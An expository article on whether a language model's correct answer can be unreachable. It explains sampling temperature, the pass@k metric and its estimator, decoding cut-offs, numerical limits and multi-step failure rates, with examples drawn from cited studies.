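# Can a correct answer be out of reach for a language model, however often it is sampled or prompted?

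## How a model samples answers and how pass@k counts them

A large language model generates text by computing probabilities for what comes next and drawing from them at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Researchers therefore often ask a model the same question many times and check whether any answer is right. Sometimes none is right. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) gave the small open model Qwen3-4B each problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, 1,024 times, then increased the number of attempts to 13,312. Some problems were never solved, and the additional attempts solved no new ones after a second model excluded correct answers that Qwen had reached by guessing.

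Suppose a model has failed a question a thousand times. The correct answer might be impossible for the model, possible but so unlikely that nobody will ever see it, or fairly likely under a different prompt. A thousand failures look much the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, we need to define exactly what an attempt is and what the usual score, pass@k, counts.

### From one token to a whole response

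Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the prompt and the text written so far to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives positive probabilities that add up to one. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

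Before the softmax, most systems divide the logits by a number T, the temperature. Writing z_v for the logit of token v, and summing over all tokens w:

P(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_w exp(z_w / T)

If three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature T = 1 are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5 the top token's probability rises to 0.87 and the last token's falls to 0.02, while at T = 2 the three probabilities are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. At T = 0 the model in principle writes the same response every time, so a thousand attempts are no more likely to produce a correct answer than one. Temperature is one part of the decoding rule, the procedure for choosing a token from the probabilities. Some rules also exclude low-ranked tokens before sampling.

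The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. This product shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. A solution of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a probability of about 0.0066. Correct answers still turn up because there are usually many ways to write one, and their probabilities add.

The temperature acts on each token draw separately, so its effect on complete texts is hard to predict. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) gives a toy language model whose outputs become less varied as the temperature rises. This can happen when an early token affects how much the rest of the text can vary, and a higher temperature makes the model more likely to pick a token after which the continuation is nearly fixed.

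Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning is sampled too, so chance affects the result before the answer begins. In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) write the probability of an answer as a sum over all possible reasoning texts, where each term is the probability of the text times the probability of the answer given that text. As an invented example, suppose that 2% of reasoning texts find the right method and lead to the right answer 90% of the time, while the other 98% lead to it 0.1% of the time. The total probability is 0.018 + 0.001, or about 1.9%, and nearly all of it comes from the 2% of texts that find the right method. The same model has a different probability of being right when it answers without reasoning first.

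### The success probability and pass@k

A verifier checks whether a response is correct. It can be an answer key for a contest problem, a set of tests for a program, a proof checker for a formal proof, or sometimes another model acting as judge. For a given model, question, prompt, decoding rule and verifier, the success probability, s, is the chance that the verifier accepts one sampled response. Changing the question, prompt, decoding rule or verifier can change s even if the model's weights stay the same.

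Attempts are independent when each starts from the same prompt and the model cannot see the others. Attempt 1,001 then has the same chance of success as attempt 1, because earlier failures don't change the model, only what an observer should believe about s. This excludes methods in which the model reflects on its last try or repairs a program after seeing it fail, as Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. For plain repeated sampling, the assumption of independence holds up well. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, compared five separate sessions of 256 attempts per question on 500 mathematics problems. They found that the success rate on a given question barely varied between sessions beyond ordinary sampling noise (a correlation of about 0.0007). They used one small model at one temperature, but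 there is little reason to expect a different result in other settings, because the software makes fresh random draws each time.

The formula follows in two steps. One attempt fails with probability 1 − s, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − s)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is what remains:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k

For a benchmark, pass@k is the average of this quantity over the questions. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show three programming problems on which Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Treated as a benchmark of three questions, they give:

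| Success probability s | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.17 | 0.170 | 0.845 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.394 | 0.993 |
| Average | 0.358 | 0.631 | 0.798 | 0.998 |

The formula has to be applied to each question before the results are averaged. Putting the average success probability, 0.358, into the formula gives 0.988 for ten attempts, but the true figure is 0.631. Bay and Yearick prove that this shortcut overstates the score whenever questions differ in difficulty. A benchmark's pass@1 therefore gives little information about any single question. A model can average 36% and still fail one question 199 times out of 200.

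### Estimating it from a finite pile of responses

Nobody observes s directly. One could draw k responses, note whether any passes, and stop there, but the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw n responses, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible handfuls of k responses that contain no correct one. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5 there are C(10, 5) = 252 handfuls, of which C(8, 5) = 56 consist only of failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 0.778.

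Chen and colleagues show that putting the measured success rate into the earlier formula gives estimates that are too low on average. Here, the measured rate of 2/10 gives 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.672. This calculation is equivalent to drawing from the ten stored responses and putting each one back, so the same failure can appear twice in one handful. The handful method is unbiased because any k of the n responses are k independent attempts, which all fail with probability (1 − s)^k. The expected share of handfuls containing only failures is therefore also (1 − s)^k.

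The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions, but a single estimate from ten responses can still be far off. It also can't estimate pass@k for k larger than n. If c = 0, the estimate is zero for every k up to n, whatever s is. For example, if s is one in ten thousand, a run of 1,000 attempts finds no correct response about nine times in ten, and the estimated pass@1,000 is then zero. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) objects to evaluations that misapply the formula by taking n to be the number of test cases run on one program, which are not separate attempts.

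When n equals k, the estimate for a question is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 if none did. Its average over the benchmark is the coverage, the share of questions that at least one attempt solved. Coverage is measured on a particular run, and pass@k is its expected value, though papers often use the two terms interchangeably.

### How repeated sampling became a subject of its own

Scoring a system on several tries began in program synthesis, where a computer can check each try by running it. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) translated pseudocode into working programs. Allowing their system 100 compilations per problem raised its success rate from 25.6% to 44.7%. The measure reached large language models with Codex, which solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100.

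These papers used repeated sampling mostly to get programs written. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) studied repeated sampling itself. They drew up to 10,000 independent responses per question, under one prompt and one set of settings, and measured how coverage changed as the number of responses grew. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults, each attempt was a complete session in which the model moved through a codebase and edited it. A DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the faults with one session per fault and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. The models could sometimes solve many questions that they usually failed on a single attempt. The measure has hardly changed since. *When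 RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), which asks whether training makes some answers harder to reach, uses the same formula and estimator, with 256 responses per question.

### Producing a correct answer and picking it out

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any sampled response is correct. A user who wants one answer also needs a way to identify the correct response. This is easy with a proof checker or a good set of tests. Without one, the common method is a majority vote, which returns the most frequent answer. Brown and colleagues found that, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the MATH benchmark of competition problems, going from 100 to 10,000 responses raised coverage from 79.8% to 95.3% but majority-vote accuracy only from 38.7% to 39.8%.

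Bay and Yearick explain why the vote stops improving. With enough responses, the most frequent answer is almost always the model's most probable answer, and further sampling doesn't change it. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.2. If no wrong answer has a probability above 0.1, the vote will be right, even though four in five responses are wrong. If one wrong answer has probability 0.3, the vote will be wrong, and more sampling makes that more certain, while pass@k on the same question rises towards 1.

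Picking an answer by the model's own confidence still misses many correct ones. Chen and colleagues drew 100 programs per problem from a further-trained version of Codex. At least one program passed the tests on 77.5% of the problems, but the one with the highest average token probability passed on only 44.5%. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines the generation-verification gap as the difference between pass@k and the success rate of the picking method. On the MATH figures above, this gap is more than 55 percentage points. A wrong vote is therefore poor evidence that an answer is out of reach, since s on that question may be well above zero.

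### Three questions inside the word "unreachable"

When someone calls an answer unreachable for a model, the claim can concern any of these:

1. Is s exactly zero? The answer is then strictly unreachable under the stated procedure, and no number of attempts will help.
2. Is s above zero but too small for the budget? If s lies far below 1/k, then k attempts will almost surely miss, and the answer is unreachable at budget k. At s = 0.000001, a thousand attempts succeed about once in a thousand such runs.
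3. Would another prompt, temperature or amount of reasoning raise s? This asks about a different procedure, with a success probability of its own.

Counting failures can't show whether s is zero or just very small. Brown and colleagues tested eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the competitive programming problems, and none solved any problem in 10,000 attempts per problem. They suspect that Pythia had seen too little code in training. That is plausible, but it would be consistent with s being either zero or very small.

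Changing the sampling settings can affect results on one question without changing the benchmark average. Grover (2026), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, found that Mixtral-8x7B scored about 30% on short arithmetic tasks at every temperature from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues also found that averages hardly changed with temperature, but they looked at single questions as well. One AIME problem asks for the number of zeros of sin(7π sin(5x)) between 0 and 2π. Qwen3-4B solved it in 2 of 1,024 attempts at T = 0.7 and in none of 1,024 at T = 0.9. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a question that the model can solve at one temperature and not at the other. The counts are weak evidence for that, because if the true success probability were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, a run of 1,024 attempts would still produce no correct answer about one time in seven.

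## When the probability of a correct answer is exactly zero

Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 0.9 cannot by itself make an answer impossible. One can even argue that no written answer is strictly unreachable at any temperature above zero:

1. Whatever the text so far, the network computes a finite logit for every token.
2. The softmax turns finite logits into positive probabilities, so every token can be drawn at every step.
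3. A response is a finite string of tokens followed by an end marker, a special token that stops generation. Its probability is a product of finitely many positive numbers, which is positive.
4. If the verifier would accept some text within the length limit, then s is at least the probability of that text, and so s is above zero.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) give the argument and its conditions in *The Invisible Leash?*: the logits are finite, nothing masks the softmax, and the generation rules permit the text. The product should include the probability of the end marker, as the formula in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) does. Without it, the product is the probability that a response begins with the text, rather than the probability that the text is the whole response.

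The guaranteed probabilities can be tiny. If the logits lie within 30 of each other and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token's guaranteed minimum probability is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁹.

The argument doesn't depend on what the model has learned. Even a network with random weights would give a positive probability to a correct solution of every AIME problem, and to gibberish as well. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) says that an ungrammatical string has a small probability, not zero. A positive s is therefore no evidence of ability. The argument's conditions also fail quite often in practice, mostly because of the software around the network.

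### Cut-offs and greedy decoding

At any point in a text, most of the tokens in the vocabulary would make no sense as the next token. Each of these is improbable, but there are tens of thousands of them, and over a long text some will come up. Many systems therefore discard the least probable tokens before each draw and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one. Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, define four common rules for deciding which tokens to discard. The table applies them to an invented case in which the next-token probabilities are 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01.

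| Rule | Tokens it keeps | Setting | Third token (0.03) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | The k most probable | k = 2 | Excluded |
| Top-p | The fewest top tokens whose probabilities add up to p | p = 0.95 | Excluded |
| Min-p | Those with at least a set fraction of the top token's probability | 0.05, so at least 0.045 | Excluded |
| Epsilon | Those above a fixed probability | 0.01 | Kept |

With p = 0.95, the rule keeps two tokens, because the top token has probability 0.90 and the top two together have 0.96. Their probabilities become 0.9375 and 0.0625, and the third token's drops from 0.03 to exactly zero. Suppose every correct solution needs the third token at this point, and the model reaches the right answer half the time after writing it. Under the plain softmax, s is 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015, and the probability that at least one of 100 attempts is correct is 0.78. Under the cut-off, s is zero,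 so every attempt fails, however many are made.

Temperature never removes a token, but it can change which tokens a cut-off removes. If the software applies a temperature of 1.5 before the cut-off, the four probabilities become 0.76, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04. The top two now add up to only 0.88, so top-p at 0.95 also keeps the third. Changing the temperature can therefore make an impossible answer possible when a cut-off is in use.

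Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, is the strictest cut-off. It is equivalent to a temperature of zero, or to top-k with k = 1, and it makes s either 0 or 1. If it gets a question wrong, the correct answer is unreachable under that rule, even if the right token was almost as probable as the one chosen.

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical case for cut-offs. It proves that if a model never underestimates a token's true log-probability by more than δ, it never overestimates a token's probability by more than 1 − e^(−δ), because the probabilities must add up to one. A threshold at that height removes every token that never occurs in the true distribution of text. But it can also remove most other tokens. For δ = 0.1 the threshold is about 0.095, which would leave only the top token in the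 example above. And when a model ranks a bad token above a good one, no threshold can remove the bad one and keep the good one.

### How often cut-offs exclude the words people choose

Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, measured how many good tokens the usual settings discard. They ran 5,261 human-written texts (fiction, Wikipedia articles and news reports) through five open models, from GPT2-XL to Falcon2-11B. At each position, the model computed next-token probabilities from the preceding human text, and the researchers checked whether the cut-off would have kept the writer's actual next token.

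Top-k excluded 18.1% of the writers' tokens at k = 10 and 8.1% at k = 50. Top-p excluded 8.0% at p = 0.9 and 3.9% at p = 0.95. The median rank of the writers' tokens was 1 or 2, so at least half were among the model's top two, but a few ranked so low that the mean was between 50 and 155. These low-ranked tokens were disproportionately from content words, the words that carry the meaning. In a separate analysis of three GPT-2 models, k = 10 excluded 42.4% of the tokens in content words and 12.0% of those in function words such as articles.

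The share of human choices that a rule excludes depends on the kind of rule as well as its strictness. In one comparison, an epsilon cut-off of 0.0003 kept 91 tokens on average and excluded 4.2% of the human choices, while top-p at 0.9 kept 86 and excluded 8.8%.

Even a low exclusion rate per token adds up over a long text. If exclusions were independent, the probability that top-p at 0.95 would exclude no token in a 200-token human passage would be 0.961²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that exclusions can depend on one another, so the rate per passage can't be calculated from the rate per token alone. Still, most long human texts are probably impossible to generate word for word under common settings.

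These rates can't be assumed to hold for mathematics or code, because the study used prose, where a writer has many acceptable ways to continue, and none of the five models is recent. Models with more post-training tend to concentrate their probability on fewer tokens, as Li and colleagues note, so fewer tokens survive the same cut-off. The prose figures don't show how often the cut-off removes a step that a solution needs.

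### Why losing a token seldom means losing the answer

A user rarely needs one particular text, and s is zero only if every text the verifier accepts contains an excluded token. If the cut-off removes "Therefore" at the start of a sentence, the model can write "So" and still reach the same result.

Li and colleagues offer some evidence of how often different wordings lead to the same final answer. Their method generates the greedy response, then returns to a point where several tokens survived the cut-off, picks a different one, and continues greedily. It abandons the new branch when ten tokens in a row match an earlier continuation. More than 85% of the abandoned branches would have ended in the same final answer. That figure covers only branches that had already rejoined an earlier text, so the share among all alternative wordings may well be lower.

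The same text can be split into tokens in many ways. Llama 2's vocabulary allows more than 10²⁶⁷ ways to split the abstract of *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024). Without a cut-off, softmax gives every split a positive probability. With a cut-off, the non-standard splits are little help, because nearly all of a text's probability usually belongs to its standard split, and the others contain odd fragments, the kind of token that a cut-off removes.

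If a model must answer with a single letter and no reasoning, it samples only one token, so it cannot answer correctly when the cut-off excludes the right letter. If the model reasons first, the probability of each letter depends on the reasoning it has written, so a letter that is excluded after one piece of reasoning can be the most likely after another.

### Masks, grammars and length limits

Some software restricts a model's output to a required form, such as a valid date or one of four options. It sets the logits of forbidden tokens to minus infinity, so the softmax gives them a probability of zero. If the output grammar allows only whole numbers and the correct answer is 3/4, the model can never output that answer, however well it reasons.

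Masks can also be harmless. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) proposes restricting a model to the standard split of each text into tokens. This rules out a vast number of token strings but no texts, since each text keeps its standard split.

A length limit makes a correct answer impossible only if the shortest acceptable response exceeds it. Under a limit of 4,096 tokens, the model can't write a program that needs at least 5,000. It could still give a contest answer such as 204, because in principle it could write the number immediately. The limit may cut off the reasoning that would have made 204 likely, so the probability of a correct answer may fall a long way, but it stays above zero.

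### The precision of the random draw

The argument also fails because computers round very small numbers to zero. The smallest positive number in the common 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so in the usual implementation of the softmax, a token gets a probability of exactly zero if its logit is more than about 104 below the highest one.

The random draw sets a tighter limit. One common method, the Gumbel-max trick, adds random noise to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total. The noise is −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, u is at most 1 − 2⁻²⁴, which caps the noise at about 16.6, according to *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (2024). With 64 bits the cap is about 36.7. At 32 bits, a token whose log-probability is 17 below that of the most probable token can win only if the most probable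 token draws low noise.

According to the documentation of JAX, a library for numerical computing, default 32-bit sampling no longer follows the stated probabilities when they fall below about 10⁻⁷. A slower mode raises the noise cap from about 16 to about 32, which lowers this limit to about 10⁻¹⁴.

This seems to do little harm in models that write one token after another. The problem was found in masked diffusion models, which start from a blanked-out text and fill it in over many steps. Switching from 64-bit to 32-bit draws lowered the entropy of their output (a measure of its variety) from 5.66 to 5.17. Imposing the 32-bit cap on 64-bit draws had almost the same effect, so the cap was the cause. The same paper found no notable problem in token-by-token generation. *GRAFT* (2026) reports a direct test of the sampling routine in PyTorch, another such library, in which improbable tokens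 came up 0.993 times as often as they should, with an error of 0.011. But the test used 400,000 draws, too few to reveal a limit near one in ten million.

Finite randomness makes nearly every long text impossible for any one prompt, though this isn't what people mean when they call an answer unreachable. Suppose each response starts from a fresh 64-bit seed and the computation is otherwise deterministic. One prompt then has at most 2⁶⁴ possible responses, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which is a tiny fraction of all 500-token texts.

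### Tokens that can never rank first

The network's last layer imposes another limit, which matters mainly for greedy decoding. The network condenses the text so far into a list of d numbers, the hidden state. Each token has its own list of d weights. To get a token's logit, the network multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The hidden state is much shorter than the vocabulary, so the logits cannot vary independently. Researchers call this restriction the softmax bottleneck. For example, the open model Olmo 3 8B, which Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) examine in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, has 100,352 tokens and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers.

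As an invented example, let d be 2 and give four tokens the weights (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, −1) and (0, 0). A hidden state (a, b) then produces the logits a, b, −a − b and 0. The first three add up to zero, so at least one of them is zero or more, and the fourth token's logit can never be larger than all the others. Ties aside, greedy decoding will not choose the fourth token in any context. Yet its probability is always positive and reaches 1/4 when a and b are both zero, so ordinary sampling can easily produce it. The same is true of any token whose weights are a weighted average of other tokens' weights, because its logit is then the same average of their logits and cannot exceed the largest of them.

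Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 150 public models for tokens that can never be the most probable, whatever the input. They found none in the seven language models and some in 13 of the 143 translation models. Most of these tokens were single characters or noise. Only two were word stems, one of them the Russian for "preliminary" without its ending, and the models had other ways to write both. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied the same code to two more language models and again found none.

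Newer work explains why the problem is rare. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues show that a given model can produce almost none of the possible complete rankings of its vocabulary. With 7 tokens and a random set of weights for d = 3, only 352 of the 5,040 possible orders can occur. It is much easier for a token to rank first, because a token at a corner of the cloud of token points can do so, and in a space with many dimensions nearly every point in a random cloud lies at a corner. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that two dimensions are enough for every token to be able to rank first if the weights are right. For example, the tokens can be spaced around a circle, with the hidden state pointing at the one that should rank first.

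Decoding rules that keep several tokens require more hidden dimensions. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, prove that a last layer can represent every set of k equally likely next tokens only if d is at least 2k. Olmo's 4,096 dimensions allow sets of up to 2,048 tokens, assuming the rest of the network can produce any hidden state. Real text seems to require fewer dimensions than the worst case. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) found that the next-token frequencies in its sample fit the restricted form well.

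That assumption about the rest of the network may not hold. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues note that the last layer may permit a ranking while no prompt leads to the hidden state it requires. Training may also fail to find suitable weights even when they exist. Godey and Artzi trained a model on an artificial language in which every text repeats one symbol. Suitable weights would make its predictions almost perfect, but learning became harder as the vocabulary grew, and with 131,072 symbols the model failed to learn at every learning rate they tried. They attribute this to the last layer, where the error signal loses 95–99% of its size as it passes back into the network. The right symbol in such a model still has a positive probability, but it is too small to be useful.

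### A property of the model and the decoding rule together

Garcés Arias and colleagues treat the excluded tokens as a property of the model and its decoding rule together. Strict unreachability should be understood the same way. Lifting a cut-off or loosening a grammar can raise an answer's probability above zero, and greedy decoding can reduce it to zero even in the strongest model. Anyone who reports that a model cannot produce an answer should therefore also report the decoding settings, including inherited defaults. Garcés Arias and colleagues point out that these defaults can impose a cut-off even when the user sets only a temperature, and a strict cut-off can make a baseline look weaker than the model is.

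Most people who call an answer unreachable mean that it is out of reach within any practical budget. Wu, Xuan and colleagues therefore count a question as accessible only if s exceeds a chosen threshold above zero. If the threshold were zero, almost every question would count as accessible to a model sampled without truncation, whether or not the model had learned anything.

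## When a correct answer is possible but too rare to find

Wu, Xuan and colleagues define the set of questions with s above a threshold ε, and also an observed set, which contains every question the model solved at least once in n attempts. Whether a question is in the observed set depends on s, n and luck.

For a fixed number of attempts, the chance of solving a question therefore rises with s, the chance that a single attempt is correct, without a sharp cutoff. A batch of 1,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of solving a question with s = 0.00001, a 63% chance with s = 0.001, and a 99% chance with s = 0.005. It takes about 0.7/s attempts to have a 50% chance of at least one correct answer, and about 3/s to have a 95% chance. Ten times as many attempts give about the same chance of solving a question with one-tenth the s.

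### Does the boundary belong to the model?

A model can solve many more problems when it is given more attempts. In tests by Wu, Xuan and colleagues, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 12% of a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles with one attempt at each, and all of them with 2,048. On a set of leg-counting problems, it solved 4% with one attempt and 40% with 1,024.

*Beyond Pass@k* argues against treating such large-budget scores as the limit of a model's reasoning. Its example is a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a pass@k of 1 on these with 8,192 attempts, but a program that picked among the 30 answers at random would too. The paper proposes Cover@τ, the share of questions for which s is at least τ. On a harder version of the same problems, Qwen did well at thresholds below 0.01 and much worse at 0.025.

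Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k − 1). Every threshold counts equally at k = 1, but at k = 100 about 95% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.03, so the score barely reflects how reliably the model solves a question.

The number of attempts can also affect which of two models seems able to answer more questions. In an invented example, model A has s = 0.9 on half the questions and s = 0 on the rest, while model B has s = 0.1 on all of them. A scores higher with up to six attempts per question, and B scores higher with seven or more.

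Under a stated procedure, a model has a success probability, s, for each question. The boundary between questions within reach and out of reach is a cutoff on s, chosen by whoever sets the budget. That choice matters a great deal for questions with s near 1 in 1,000, but hardly at all for those near 1 in a trillion, because nobody could pay for enough attempts.

### How a chain of steps produces a tiny probability

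Problems with many steps can easily have success probabilities that small. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, the model gets each one right with probability 1/2, and any wrong step ruins the result. Then s, the probability that an attempt succeeds, is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, and the model needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. With forty such steps, s is about 1 in 10¹², and the model needs about 760 billion attempts for the same chance.

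| Chance of getting each step right | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1.05 million | 1 in 1.1 trillion |
| 0.9 | 35% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 82% | 67% |

If a model has a 1/2 chance of getting each step right, ten times as many attempts make up for only about 3.3 more steps. Raising the chance per step helps far more. At 0.9 per step, the forty-step solution needs only 47 attempts for even odds of success. A moderate improvement in a model can thus make a practically unreachable answer easy to find.

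*LEAD* (2026) describes the same pattern in puzzles and algorithmic tasks. Accuracy falls quickly as the number of steps grows, even when each step is simple and the plan is obvious. Larger models make fewer errors per step, but the errors still compound.

### When the multiplication goes wrong

The probability s always equals the probability that step 1 succeeds, times the probability that step 2 succeeds given that step 1 did, and so on. The table relies on a stronger assumption, that a step's chance of success is the same whatever happened before it. Without this assumption, we can infer little about s from the success rates of the separate steps. If ten steps each succeed in half of the attempts, s can be as high as 1/2, when they all succeed in the same attempts, or as low as zero, when two of them never succeed in the same attempt.

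*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption on agents, which are models that carry out jobs by operating software. Each job was a chain of up to 20 subtasks that involved calling web services. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks when it did them on their own. If success on each subtask were independent, it would pass about 35% (0.949²⁰) of the longest chains, but it passed 72.7% of them.

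Some of this gap comes from the grading. A chain is graded only on its last subtask and any earlier ones that later work depends on, so an agent can pass without completing all 20. The median successful run on the longest chains made only 14 calls. Wan and colleagues also think success is correlated within a chain, since a model that handles the early subtasks in one simulated environment tends to handle the later ones. That is plausible, but the full 38-point gap can't be counted as evidence for it because the grading explains part of the gap.

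Errors can also cause more errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a model's accuracy at a given turn falls as the share of mistakes in its earlier output rises. This happened in larger models too, but Qwen3 models that reason before answering had stable accuracy at turn 100 whatever the earlier error rate.

The effect on s depends on whether the model can recover from a mistake. If any mistake makes the final answer wrong, s depends only on the accuracy at each step among attempts with no earlier mistakes. The average accuracy at late steps is lower than this because it includes attempts that had already gone wrong, so multiplying the averages underestimates s. If the model can go back and fix a mistake, the product may also be too low, though less so when one mistake tends to lead to others.

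### Eleven runs at one research problem

We may learn little from the step rates. One example comes from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 attempted the benchmark's 48 top-tier problems ten more times. In one of those runs, it solved a problem by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki that no model had solved before.

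Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* examines eleven runs at the problem, presumably these ten and an earlier one. Each run started from scratch and used more than 100,000 tokens of reasoning. The correct answer is a large integer, the exact value of a sum over a family of algebraic objects. Naskręcki produced the report with the coding agent Claude Code. It divides the official solution into seven steps and marks each step in each run as found in full, found in part or missed. The report's total scores per run don't match these marks, so the counts below come from the marks.

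| Step | Found in full | Found in part | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify a simpler underlying structure | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 2. Compute a key invariant of the objects | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 3. Recognise that the objects belong to a special class | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 4. Derive explicit auxiliary objects | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 5. Express the count through those auxiliary objects | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 6. Determine which cases meet the constraints | 3 | 4 | 4 |
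| 7. Use a symmetry to simplify the final calculation | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Only one of the 11 runs found all seven steps and gave the correct answer. Multiplying the seven rates of full discovery gives a chance of about 1 in 93,000, but this assumes that the steps are independent. In fact they clustered within runs. All five runs that completed step 1 also completed step 2, and four runs completed no steps. The product also depends heavily on the one successful run. Without it, the rates for steps 3, 5 and 7 would be zero, making the product zero too.

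Together, the ten failed runs contain complete versions of only steps 1, 2, 4 and 6, so nobody could have assembled the full solution by copying finished steps from them. Naskręcki describes the runs as jointly covering most of the solution, which is true if partial discoveries count.

Eleven runs are too few to show which step is the main obstacle. Naskręcki names step 7, which only one run completed, but steps 3 and 5 were also completed only once each. The only run to complete steps 1 to 6 also completed step 7, so we don't know how hard step 7 is for a run that gets that far. The report also finds that runs which submitted a program got much further than the others, and suggests that writing code forces more rigorous thinking. It could equally be that a run with no understanding of the problem has nothing to program.

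Eleven runs also don't determine s precisely, since one success in eleven is compatible with any value from about 0.2% to 41%. The estimate of 1 in 11 is more likely to be too high than too low, because the problem drew attention when a run solved it. Even if s were exactly 1/11, all eleven runs would fail 35% of the time, and the problem would then have stayed on the list of problems no model had solved.

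### Many attempts, one mistake

The wrong answers in Naskręcki's report showed clear patterns. Three runs extrapolated from small cases and gave answers 6.4% to 6.8% too high. Two others answered zero because both made the same conceptual error. All eleven runs started with the same three pieces of work.

In *SWE-Trail*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of repetition in software repair by having the model GLM-5.1 make five independent attempts at each of 300 issues from real code repositories. It solved 37 issues on every attempt, 51 on some attempts and 212 on none. On average, one attempt per issue solved 58.4 issues, and the second attempt added 13.1, the third 8.0, the fourth 5.1 and the fifth 3.4.

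For each pair of attempts at an issue, they then divided the number of files that both attempts had edited by the number that either had edited. A value of 1 means that the two attempts changed exactly the same files. They could calculate this for 198 of the 212 never-solved issues. The average was 0.841, and on 93 of the issues every pair of attempts scored 1. The attempts' sequences of actions were less alike, with a similarity of 0.503 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the agent tended to reach the same files through different actions.

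This does not prove that the agent was looking in the wrong place. On the issues it always solved, the file overlap was higher still, at 0.918, since there is often only one sensible file to edit. Failed attempts may have found the right file and made the wrong change. Li, Yu and colleagues say that the overlap doesn't explain the failures. 348 of the 1,500 attempts ended in a timeout or a fault in the software that ran them, so some issues may count as never solved for reasons unrelated to the agent's ideas.

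Sometimes a single decision shows why an attempt failed. On one issue, in the programming language Rust, the model edited the code in every failed attempt and then kept reading without running any tests. For 43 of the issues with mixed results, GLM-5.1 itself and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol each compared a successful attempt with a similar failed one, looking for a point where the next actions differed but both were reasonable at the time. GLM-5.1 found such a point in 31 issues and GPT-5.6-Sol in 26, with 20 issues in common.

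Independent attempts can still repeat each other in this way, because they all draw on the same narrow set of ideas. If the model makes the same early mistake 99.9% of the time and can't recover from it, s is at most 0.001, however well the model would continue after the right choice. Several hundred failed attempts may then all be the same idea in different words.

### Answers that depend on missing information

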